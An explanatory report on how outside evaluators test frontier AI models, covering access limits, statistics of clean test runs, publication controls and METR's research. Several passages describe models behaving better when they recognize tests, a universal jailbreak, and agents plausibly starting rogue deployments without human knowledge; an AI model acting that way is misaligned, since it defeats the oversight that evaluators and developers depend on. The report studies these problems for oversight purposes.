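| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days |

Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that outsiders rarely got access more than a few weeks before launch.

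With so little time, evaluators mostly run tests they already have. They can't easily design new ones for an unfamiliar behavior or repeat those that went wrong. This helps explain why Apollo declined to assess Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo received its first checkpoint 12 days before launch and, according to the system card, expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. The blogger thezvi wrote in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a few days were "not enough time," but thought proper testing would probably have supported the release.

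Longer testing has drawbacks for developers too, because it can delay a launch. If evaluators start early, the model may change so much that their results no longer apply to the version people use.

Computing power limits testing in the same way. Suppose one attempt at a long task takes a day and the developer lets an evaluator run 20 attempts at once. Three hundred attempts would take 15 days, about twice as long as several of the periods in the table. At $1,000 of computing per attempt, all 300 would cost $300,000.

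### What 300 clean runs can prove

Even 300 attempts prove less than they seem to. Suppose a model never does anything dangerous in 300 test runs. If the chance of a dangerous act is p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

A model that acted dangerously 1% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 300 runs. Passing therefore can't rule out 10,000 dangerous actions in a million uses, though the true number may be zero. To lower the bound from 1% to one in a million, the evaluator would need about three million clean runs.

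Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

Real tests can be much weaker than this calculation suggests, because the runs are often not independent. An evaluator might write 10 scenarios and run each 30 times. If runs of the same scenario have a correlation of ρ, the 300 runs are equivalent to roughly 300 / (1 + 29ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.2, that is about 44 runs, and the upper bound rises to 6.6%, or 66,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. If every run of a scenario ended the same way, the evaluator would have only 10 independent results, and the bound would be 26%.

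Models may also behave better when they recognize a test. Forkast reported that in Apollo's tests, a GPT-5.5 checkpoint expressed awareness of being evaluated in 43% of samples, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 16%. If a model notices 43% of tests and always behaves well when it does, only 171 of the 300 runs provide evidence about ordinary use, and the upper bound becomes 1.7%.

A model may recognize a test without writing that it has. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, therefore examine whether models can distinguish tests from real use as well as whether they tend to. If a model recognized every test and behaved well each time, even three million clean runs would give no evidence of how it behaves in real use.

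Deeper access can sometimes replace a large number of runs. If the dangerous choice depends on a single word, an evaluator who can see the model's probabilities may spot a one-in-10,000 chance of that choice in a single run. This works less well for long tasks, where a model could do harm in many ways.

### Why developers hold back

Developers have good reasons to limit access. A thief who copied a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, would have a product that cost tens of millions of dollars or more to train. Even narrow access can expose trade secrets, since researchers have worked out part of a commercial model's structure from its next-token probabilities. Training data may include customers' private information. A malicious evaluator could use a model without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. An evaluator who works for several developers might also unintentionally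 pass ideas between them.

Other reasons for limiting access mainly protect the developer from criticism. Bucknall and colleagues note that keeping training data secret can help a developer defend itself against copyright claims. Charnock and colleagues write that one risk of deeper access is damage to the developer's reputation if concerning behavior becomes public. But finding such behavior is part of an evaluator's job.

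Hurel and colleagues drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, including some from frontier developers, to build an Access-Risk Matrix. It rates how much each kind of access could contribute to eight security problems. A high rating means an attack would be much harder without that access, and a medium rating means the access helps. The table leaves out the low ratings.

| What the evaluator gets | High risk | Medium risk |
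|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Bypassing safeguards | Model theft, harmful use, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Permission to read the model's internals | Model theft, accidental exposure | Copying the developer's methods, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Permission to change the model's internals | Tampering, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the evaluation | Model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials |
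| Configuration settings | None | Bypassing safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, access that outlasts the evaluation |
| Training data | Copying the developer's methods, accidental exposure | Tampering, harmful use, stolen credentials |
| Test data and results | Accidental exposure | Copying the developer's methods, bypassing safeguards, stolen credentials |
| Connected tools | Access that outlasts the evaluation | Bypassing safeguards |
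| Computing infrastructure | Stolen credentials, access that outlasts the evaluation | Model theft, tampering, harmful use, accidental exposure |

The many high risk ratings in the matrix give developers less reason to refuse access than they seem to. The matrix rates the risk that evaluators will use queries to bypass safeguards as high, but paying customers can try to do the same. Permission to change a model is the riskiest kind of access, but a developer can give the evaluator an isolated copy to retrain. Accounts that expire automatically remove much of the risk that evaluators will still have access after the evaluation ends.

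In 2023 Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved outside researchers, and the complete model, including its weights, leaked onto the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Most of the report's other examples, such as criminals building a hacking chatbot from a freely available model, did not involve evaluators.

Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to revision. Google supported the project, which matters because the matrix covers only the risks of granting access. It omits the harm that could follow if a developer refused access and an evaluator therefore missed a dangerous capability.

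### Evaluators need secrets too

Evaluators such as SecureBio and Epoch keep some tests private. But evaluators usually reach the model through the developer's servers, where the developer could record every question. Some developers offer customers a setting that stores no data, but Bucknall and colleagues were unsure whether evaluators get it or could check that it works. ARC Prize created its "semi-private" puzzles to avoid sending its fully private ones through developers' servers.

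Bucknall and colleagues call it a mutual privacy problem when the developer wants to hide some of what the evaluator needs to know about the model, and the evaluator wants to hide some of what the developer needs to know about the evaluation. The developer needs to know about the evaluation because it wants proof that the evaluator is following the agreed rules and keeping the model secure. Developers have had a stronger case for watching evaluators closely since Irregular's tests reached real companies, but watching may also let them see the test questions.

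A company can exploit knowledge of a test, as Volkswagen did. Software in its cars used steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure to detect official emissions tests, and cut back the emission controls at other times. An AI developer wouldn't need software to detect a test, because it usually knows when an evaluator is testing. It also controls the servers, so it could supply a safer version of the model for the test and a different one to customers. A unique identifier for each version would help evaluators check for this, although someone would still have to verify that the developer assigned the identifiers honestly.

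Several methods could protect both sides:

- A secure enclave is a sealed area of a computer chip that even the machine's operator can't look into. The developer could put in the model and the evaluator its questions, and only the agreed results would come out. Tlaie and Farrell considered this the most promising option in 2025, but didn't know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. One early trial could run only benchmarks and revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator.
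- Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it. In 2025 it was far from ready for large language models.
- A zero-knowledge proof could show that a model had met a standard without revealing its weights. The proposals that Bucknall and colleagues reviewed still let the developer see the whole evaluation.
- A trusted intermediary could see both the model and the questions and tell each side only what it needs to know. This requires no new technology, but the developer would have to give up some control, and both sides would have to agree on whom to trust.

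Tlaie and Farrell preferred evaluations on the developer's premises but thought legal and political obstacles made them hard to arrange. In late 2026, developers agreed to host embedded evaluators, which puts part of this idea into practice. Working on site does more to protect the model's weights than the evaluator's questions.

### How access shapes a conclusion

Two evaluators could both write, "We found no evidence that this model sabotages research," one after three days of reading the model's answers and the other after six weeks with its chain of thought, earlier checkpoints and a version without safeguards. Both statements would be true, but the second would be much stronger evidence. A developer that grants only the first kind of access can therefore get a reassuring statement without asking the evaluator to change its report.

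Access can also determine whether an evaluator can check a fix. In six hours of expert work, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak, a technique that got around GPT-5.5's safeguards. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that its own outside testers had confirmed this. But UK AISI could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. UK AISI could publish its findings on the earlier version, but the public had to rely on OpenAI's account of the version customers would use.

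A developer can also withhold a model from an evaluator until after release. In September 2026, eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that UK AISI had no early access to Claude Mythos 5.1. Earlier evaluations had led Anthropic to change its defenses before launch. The institute could still find problems after release, but Anthropic could no longer fix them before people used the model.

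Developers can also give evaluators assurances instead of documents. In one evaluation described by Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. That is more useful than no information, but METR would have learned more from seeing the results, including whether OpenAI's tests were good enough to reveal a contradiction.

Evaluators can make these limits easier to see by listing what they received, as METR did for GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's list mentions no earlier checkpoints, fine-tuning or training data, so a reader can tell that METR had little chance to find a problem that only those would reveal.

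## What are evaluators allowed to publish?

Evaluators can learn much more about a company than they are allowed to publish. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research examined the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They gave OpenAI a 61-page report but had agreed to publish only a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood had no independent right to disclose any removals.

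### Who controls the text

Agreements between developers and evaluators can include several terms about publication:

- A veto lets the developer block the whole text. OpenAI had this power over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol.
- A right to redact lets the developer remove particular information and leaves the rest to the evaluator.
- A right to comment lets the developer read a draft and ask for changes, which the evaluator can refuse.
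- A right to describe redactions lets the evaluator tell readers that something is missing and whether its conclusions depend on it.
- Silence about the engagement means that outsiders may never learn that it took place.

A developer's right to redact can be almost as strong as a veto if the contract defines the evaluator's own results as confidential, as OpenAI's published excerpts do, because the developer could then remove almost everything the evaluator had to publish.

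Comments can also change a report, even if the evaluator is free to ignore them. METR and Redwood edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack after OpenAI gave feedback on it. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also acknowledged that their worry about deterring developers from bringing in outsiders after serious incidents had shaped how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

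Evaluators can make such influence visible by publishing both the original and revised versions of a review. METR (2026) did this with its review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. When METR updated the review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make, it kept the original online and listed the differences.

### Why developers want control

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control." OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence." But two people told Reuters that, as recently as October 5, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*).

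The companies worried that evaluators working on their premises could take trade secrets to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time. Such a ban would protect secrets, but because there are so few qualified evaluators, it would also let one developer keep some of them from working for its competitors.

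Technology companies usually stop the firms they work with from sharing confidential information, so the request was not unusual. But the same information can be valuable to a rival and important for judging a model's risk. For example, a new training method could be a company's most valuable secret and also the reason its model learned to deceive people. An evaluator could report the deception without revealing the method, but could not explain why it occurred.

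Anthropic told Reuters that the description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and what they published. It reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while they learned how its models operate and built a working relationship. New evaluators are therefore in a similar position to SecureBio, whose publication rights Anthropic may expand after the current review.

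OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. METR and Redwood did not have the right to disclose this in their summer review of OpenAI's monitoring system, which they published nine days after the Reuters story. They said they expected more transparency in future.

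By October 8, Anthropic had become more flexible in talks with some evaluators, according to one of Reuters' sources. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that Anthropic later gave up any veto over METR's findings and that OpenAI agreed not to request redactions from Apollo simply because a finding was unfavorable.

### METR's own secrecy rules

Evaluators also restrict what their own staff can say. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted even within METR. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved may know an unreleased model's capabilities, its developer and the timing of METR's evaluation. METR shares its own methods and tasks more widely among its staff, and eventually publishes much of that work.

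METR staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda," and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab," even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is. New employees practice answering awkward questions in mock interviews. METR also warns staff about less obvious leaks, such as a calendar entry on a meeting room display, or a bet on a public prediction market about something they know from their work. Staff should not even confirm that METR lacks access to a model, because people could then work out which models it does have access to.

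METR says these rules protect the access and information that developers, governments and other research organizations give it. It is mainly concerned about leaks through conversation or its computer systems. Limiting what each person knows also limits the damage a disloyal employee could do. Without such precautions, a developer would have good reason to refuse METR access to an unreleased model.

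The rules also limit criticism. METR's staff may comment on developers only on the basis of public information. They can point out that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends, but outside official communications they should avoid sweeping claims, such as that no company has a model close to being able to do a certain task. This is sensible because listeners would assume that METR had seen the models. But if an employee learned privately that a company's public claims were misleading, any correction would have to come from METR officially, and METR could make it only if its agreement with the company allowed it.

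### Four companies in one report

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 shows how an evaluator can avoid a veto over what it publishes and still withhold information. METR examined whether AI agents working inside frontier developers could start a "rogue deployment," a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

Each company let METR use its most capable internal models, read their raw chains of thought, and see non-public information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided what non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before it planned to publish. It did not ask for their approval, though it made minor edits in response to their comments.

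Each company could also leave at any point before approving the release of its information, and METR would not reveal that it had left. Readers therefore know that four companies finished the process but cannot tell whether any others dropped out.

The companies could also redact or anonymize information about themselves. METR mentioned these changes only if it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It acknowledged that the redactions had removed several interesting details supporting its main claims, and that it had "a relatively high bar" for disputing redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment." METR connected these decisions to its need for strong working relationships with the companies.

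METR wrote that it stood by its "claims and conclusions even in light of these considerations." It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not highly robust ones. The process therefore allowed a conclusion that was unwelcome to the companies. But the conclusion was about the industry as a whole, which made it easier for each company to accept than a criticism of its own practices.

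A careful writer would leave out a weakly supported claim whether or not it offended anyone. But if METR was less strict with claims that made the companies look good, the report could favor the companies even if every sentence in it was true. METR's account gives no sign that this happened, but it describes only the unflattering claims METR dropped, so readers cannot check whether METR held flattering claims to the same standard.

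METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Buck, a Redwood Research staff member who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues that easy comparisons help put pressure on companies but make it riskier for them to share private information. METR's choice probably helped it keep four competitors in the same project, but it also protected whichever of them was the most careless.

### Conclusions that rest on private facts

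Buck calls it "evidence-laundering" when an assessor uses private evidence to reach a public conclusion, such as that things look fine, without stating the facts behind it. He does not mean the term as a criticism. It does not apply when an evaluator reports a specific fact, even if readers cannot check it.

The argument for this practice is that the public would otherwise have only the company's word. A qualified outsider who has seen the evidence can at least say whether it supports the company's claim. The argument against it is that the company gains the support of a respected evaluator, while skeptics can't examine the evidence themselves.

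Both arguments apply to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

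This time METR had the right to tell readers about the redactions. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR conceded the public had to trust its judgment more than was ideal.

Much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Other experts would have been especially useful because they might have interpreted it differently. Readers lose less by relying on a single honest evaluator when the evidence is clear.

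Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would expose commercially sensitive information and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

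His argument is reasonable, but it would justify more secrecy as the findings became more alarming. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result because it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Investors might welcome the news that its models were improving twice as fast, especially from a nonprofit that takes no money from the company. METR's estimate may still have been right, but investors could not check it either.

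Evaluators can reduce how much trust they ask of readers. When METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot risk report in 2025, it saw the drafts with and without redactions and commented on what Anthropic chose to remove. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had informed its conclusions, so readers could see which conclusions they still had to take on trust. The updated review also drew on an earlier one, for which METR had read five passages missing from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

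### How much a clean report is worth

Publication terms affect what readers can learn. Suppose outside evaluators test 100 models, 20 of which have a serious problem, and detect 70% of the problems with no false alarms. They find 14 problems and miss six.

If they report everything honestly, they publish 86 clean reports: 80 on models without a serious problem and six on models whose problem they missed. The chance that a model with a clean report has a serious problem is:

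6 / 86 ≈ 7%

Now suppose that, under pressure from developers, the evaluators write up half of the 14 detected problems as clean. There are now 93 clean reports, and 13 of those models have a serious problem:

13 / 93 ≈ 14%

A clean report has become half as reassuring, and nothing in it would alert a reader to the change.

Developers could instead keep the bad reports from coming out at all. Suppose all 14 detected problems end in silence, and 30% of the other 86 engagements also go unpublished for harmless reasons, such as a canceled product. That adds 25.8 engagements on average, including 1.8 in which the evaluators missed a problem. The chance that a model has a serious problem if its evaluation ended in silence is:

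(14 + 1.8) / (14 + 25.8) ≈ 40%

Clean reports are still as reliable as they were under full honesty, with a 7% chance that the model has a problem. Silence therefore does less damage than false reassurance, but only if readers notice it, which requires knowing that the evaluation took place. Suppose another 100 models have had no outside testing, and 20 of them have serious problems. A reader who doesn't know which models evaluators tested sees about 140 with no report, of which about 36, or 26%, have a problem. That is not much higher than the 20% the reader would have assumed anyway.

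Announcing engagements would help most if evaluators also published reports on nearly all of them. If only 10% of the harmless engagements went unpublished, an announced engagement with no published report would have a 65% chance of involving a serious problem, and a developer would find it much harder to hide a bad report. According to Reuters, METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow evaluators to publish assessments promptly and be open about redactions and limits on access.

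Outsiders cannot currently do this calculation with real numbers, because METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the reports METR has published, not every engagement it has begun. Under its confidentiality rules, METR also does not reveal which developer it is working with or when. An evaluator could avoid this problem by announcing a contract to assess a company's models over the coming year, without revealing which models or their release dates.

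Readers would also have to be willing to treat a company's silence as a bad sign, and companies would object. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a project that rates AI developers, which at first rated Google poorly for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind said this made the ratings less credible. In the earlier example, where 40% of the models with unpublished evaluations have a serious problem, a company that complained about unfair suspicion would be right more often than not.

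## What can evaluators find out without a company's permission?

Evaluators do much of their most influential work with released models, paid volunteers and public documents. They don't need a developer's permission for this work, and no developer has a right to approve what they publish. Working this way, METR has measured AI progress, studied programmers and compared safety policies, and Apollo has written about how companies use AI internally.

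### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR introduced its best-known measure, the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). The method, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out, has three steps:

1. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful attempts. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
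2. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Software scores the attempts, and METR's staff review any that look like cheating.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task, then finds the length at which that chance is 50%.

The curve has this form:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. Setting the chance to 80% and solving for t gives the formula that METR (2026) uses for its stricter measure:

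80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 12 hours, the 80% horizon is three hours when β is 1, but only about 1.2 hours when β is 0.6. A model with a high headline figure may therefore be dependable only on much shorter tasks.

The time horizon measures the difficulty of the task, though people often take it to mean how long an AI can work alone. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers, because the testers lack the background knowledge of someone who already works on a project.

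### What the chart shows now

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks a model fails as well as tasks it solves to locate the model's limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had. David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy."

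In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. The next month it could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR added much longer tasks in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that models can finish was doubling about every 3.6 months. The new tasks have not solved METR's measurement problem, since *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also warns that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure."

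Part of the difficulty is cost. Task lengths that double every 3.6 months grow about tenfold in a year. At $50 an hour, timing one person costs $2,000 for a 40-hour task and $20,000 for a 400-hour task. METR needs many tasks, and preferably several people for each.

Software also can't score every kind of work, so METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its employees judge the results. The employees considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on these tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

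### Outsiders can argue with the evidence

METR publishes its data and code, so critics can test its results as well as dispute them. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR timed a small, biased sample of its peers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how uncertainty in the human times affects the results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

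This reanalysis supports METR's claim about the speed of progress but weakens any claim about exactly how capable a model is. ErnestScribbler could not test whether more skilled people had attempted the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time, and asked METR for the data. Even so, readers can check far more here than in METR's report on Anthropic, which was published the same month with most of its best evidence redacted.

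A harder objection is that only the companies have some of the data. For example, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. From March to October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight.

METR's curve gives a rough idea of what the October figures mean. Take the middle of each range as 2.8 and 5.7 hours, so that the second is twice the first. On this curve, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by 2^β:

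2^β = (0.46/0.54) / (0.35/0.65) ≈ 1.58, so β ≈ 0.66

h ≈ 2.8 × (0.46/0.54)^(1/0.66) ≈ 2.2 hours

On OpenAI's real work, agents had a time horizon of about two hours, compared with a working week on METR's tasks. The same curve puts the time horizon for 80% success at about 16 minutes. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, gives the same 80% horizon for OpenAI after adjusting for flawed tasks and tools, and nine minutes for Google.

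The two kinds of hour differ because OpenAI's researchers already know their projects, while METR's testers start without that familiarity. METR has also said repeatedly that its tasks are cleaner than real jobs. Even so, the gap is so large that the public chart is a poor guide to how much AI speeds up AI research. Outsiders could see the gap only because OpenAI and Google chose to publish.

### The programmers who thought AI was helping

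METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools didn't need an AI company's cooperation. METR recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on major open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. The programmers listed 246 real tasks from their own projects, most of them broken into pieces of an hour or two. METR then randomly decided for each task whether the programmer could use AI.

The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had saved them 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

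The result was unwelcome to companies selling coding tools, especially those that relied on customers' own reports of time saved. The study had a small sample and used tools from early 2025, and its programmers knew their projects unusually well, which left less for AI to add. A company with the right to approve the study could have cited any of these limits as a respectable reason to delay it.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported the results from more than 800 tasks:

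| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Returning programmers, later study | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New programmers, later study | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR said this data was an unreliable guide. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they did not want to do without AI. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR thought programmers were likely faster with AI by early 2026, but could not say by how much.

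METR published a result that embarrassed the industry. It later published reasons to stop relying on that result, which critics who had enjoyed quoting it had no reason to want. Neither report seems to have served a patron.

### Reading what companies publish

Evaluators can also learn a lot by comparing companies' safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares what 12 companies say they will do about severe risks, including when they will test models and how they will secure them. Sixteen companies promised such policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* named six that had not published one, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. Two others, IBM and Samsung, had published something else.

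METR also tracks revisions to company policies. Its *Published company policies* lists versions of Anthropic's policy from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4, so readers can see what the company changed, including any promise it weakened without announcing it.

This work is less critical than it could be. METR describes what the policies have in common and says that listing a policy is not an endorsement. METR also has some interest in the idea of such policies looking like a success, because it offers to help companies write them and, as it wrote in the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements*, it introduced the idea in 2023.

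METR and Apollo have both used public information to argue that the usual tests come too late. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that safety policies, and METR's own past work, concentrate on testing before release. But a thief could steal a model before its release, and the company's own staff may already be using it. Pre-release testing suits cars and toys because they mainly endanger the customer.

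Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* summarizes the economic argument in Apollo's 2025 report on internal deployment: a company can use its best model to automate scarce research talent and pull ahead of competitors, "all while being sheltered from external oversight." The most advanced systems might then exist only inside companies. Apollo particularly examined the danger of a misaligned model corrupting the research that produces its successors, and of a small group gaining power without anyone noticing. It also reviewed existing laws and other industries' rules, and found little that governed AI used inside companies.

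Apollo's argument was about incentives and possible scenarios, and Apollo could not measure how much companies were using their AI systems internally. METR later looked inside four companies for its Frontier Risk Report, but it needed their permission.

### What stays out of sight

Evaluators who study only public models can miss that progress is speeding up. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* argues that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could still make a case that its pace had barely changed, apart from one jump, but that including the unreleased models made that case untenable.

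Evaluators can also lose access to old models. When METR moved to a larger set of tasks in January 2026, it re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models (METR, 2026). It left out some because they were too weak to matter or needed different software, and others because developers had withdrawn them from public use.

Developers also decide who can use the models they do sell. OpenAI's terms forbid customers from bypassing its safety measures, which researchers have to do to test those measures. In early 2024 the artist Reid Southen said that Midjourney, an image-generation company, had banned him after he showed that its model could reproduce scenes from films.

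### A safe harbor for researchers

Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues proposed a remedy in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). They asked developers to make two promises to people who test models in good faith:

- The legal promise is not to sue researchers who follow established rules for reporting the flaws they find.
- The technical promise is not to suspend their accounts. Universities or other independent bodies could approve researchers in advance, and a researcher whose account the company closed could appeal.

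More than 100 researchers and other supporters signed an open letter backing the idea. Developers adopted it only in part. Several already protected people who reported conventional security flaws, and OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. But Anthropic and Meta kept the sole right to decide who was acting in good faith. A promise not to sue also doesn't prevent a company from suspending a researcher's account.

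Developers can have trouble telling researchers from attackers. A biologist checking whether a model refuses dangerous requests may type the same prompts as someone planning an attack, and the company sees only the prompts. Having a university approve researchers in advance would help the company identify them without letting it choose its own critics. Researchers would still need permission, but from the university rather than the company whose product might fail.

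### Does this make evaluators harder to silence?

METR's public work gives it some bargaining power. OpenAI and Anthropic have fought to outdo each other's time horizons, according to The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?*, and investors closely study METR's chart of them. If a developer shut METR out, its released models would still appear on the chart. Donors can also see the work they are paying for without waiting for a company to approve a report.

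Companies compete to top the chart, though, and leading it is good publicity, so its fame is weak evidence that METR would criticize them. The trial of programmers is better evidence, because its first result gave no AI company anything to advertise.

Other evaluators can do less without a company's permission. Apollo can write about policy and test released models for scheming, and SecureBio can measure how often a public model refuses dangerous requests, but both need developers' help for much of their most important work.

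Public work also usually arrives after the decision it might have influenced. METR typically needs at least one or two weeks for a time horizon evaluation, and if it had no early access, customers will have been using the model all that time. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that the evidence that most alarmed AI safety researchers in November 2026 came from METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic, and critics doubted that METR could act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needed. Without that cooperation, METR could remain a respected research group, but it could no longer answer the questions about unreleased models that now worry its own staff most.

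## Have evaluators criticized the models and companies they assessed?

METR has often criticized the companies that give it access, mostly for weak tests and arguments. But when it has judged how dangerous a model was overall, it has usually agreed with the developer. Its 2025 and 2026 reports show what it was willing to say publicly and how OpenAI and Anthropic responded.

### The 2025 reports

METR's evaluations of o3 and GPT-5 are dated April 16 and August 7, 2025, the days OpenAI released those models. Any criticism in the evaluations therefore reached the public too late to affect the launches.

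According to Longterm Wiki's *Details about METR's evaluation of OpenAI GPT-5*, METR considered whether GPT-5 could contribute to a catastrophe by automating AI research, by copying itself and escaping human control, or by sabotage. It estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. METR concluded that further small improvements to models like GPT-5 were unlikely to create risks through automated research or rogue copies.

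That conclusion covered models that did not yet exist, and METR built on it in November when it assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes, and called the model a "low-risk incremental improvement." METR reasoned partly that OpenAI had not changed the model's design or training incentives in ways that mattered for risk, which it could hardly have known without OpenAI's help. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the assessment, as it later did for the post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

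When METR reviewed the gpt-oss experiments, it gave OpenAI criticism that the company could still use, and OpenAI has said which outside recommendations it adopted. On October 23, 2025, about eleven weeks after the model's release, METR published its own account of what it had recommended and how OpenAI responded. Most engagements leave no public record of this kind.

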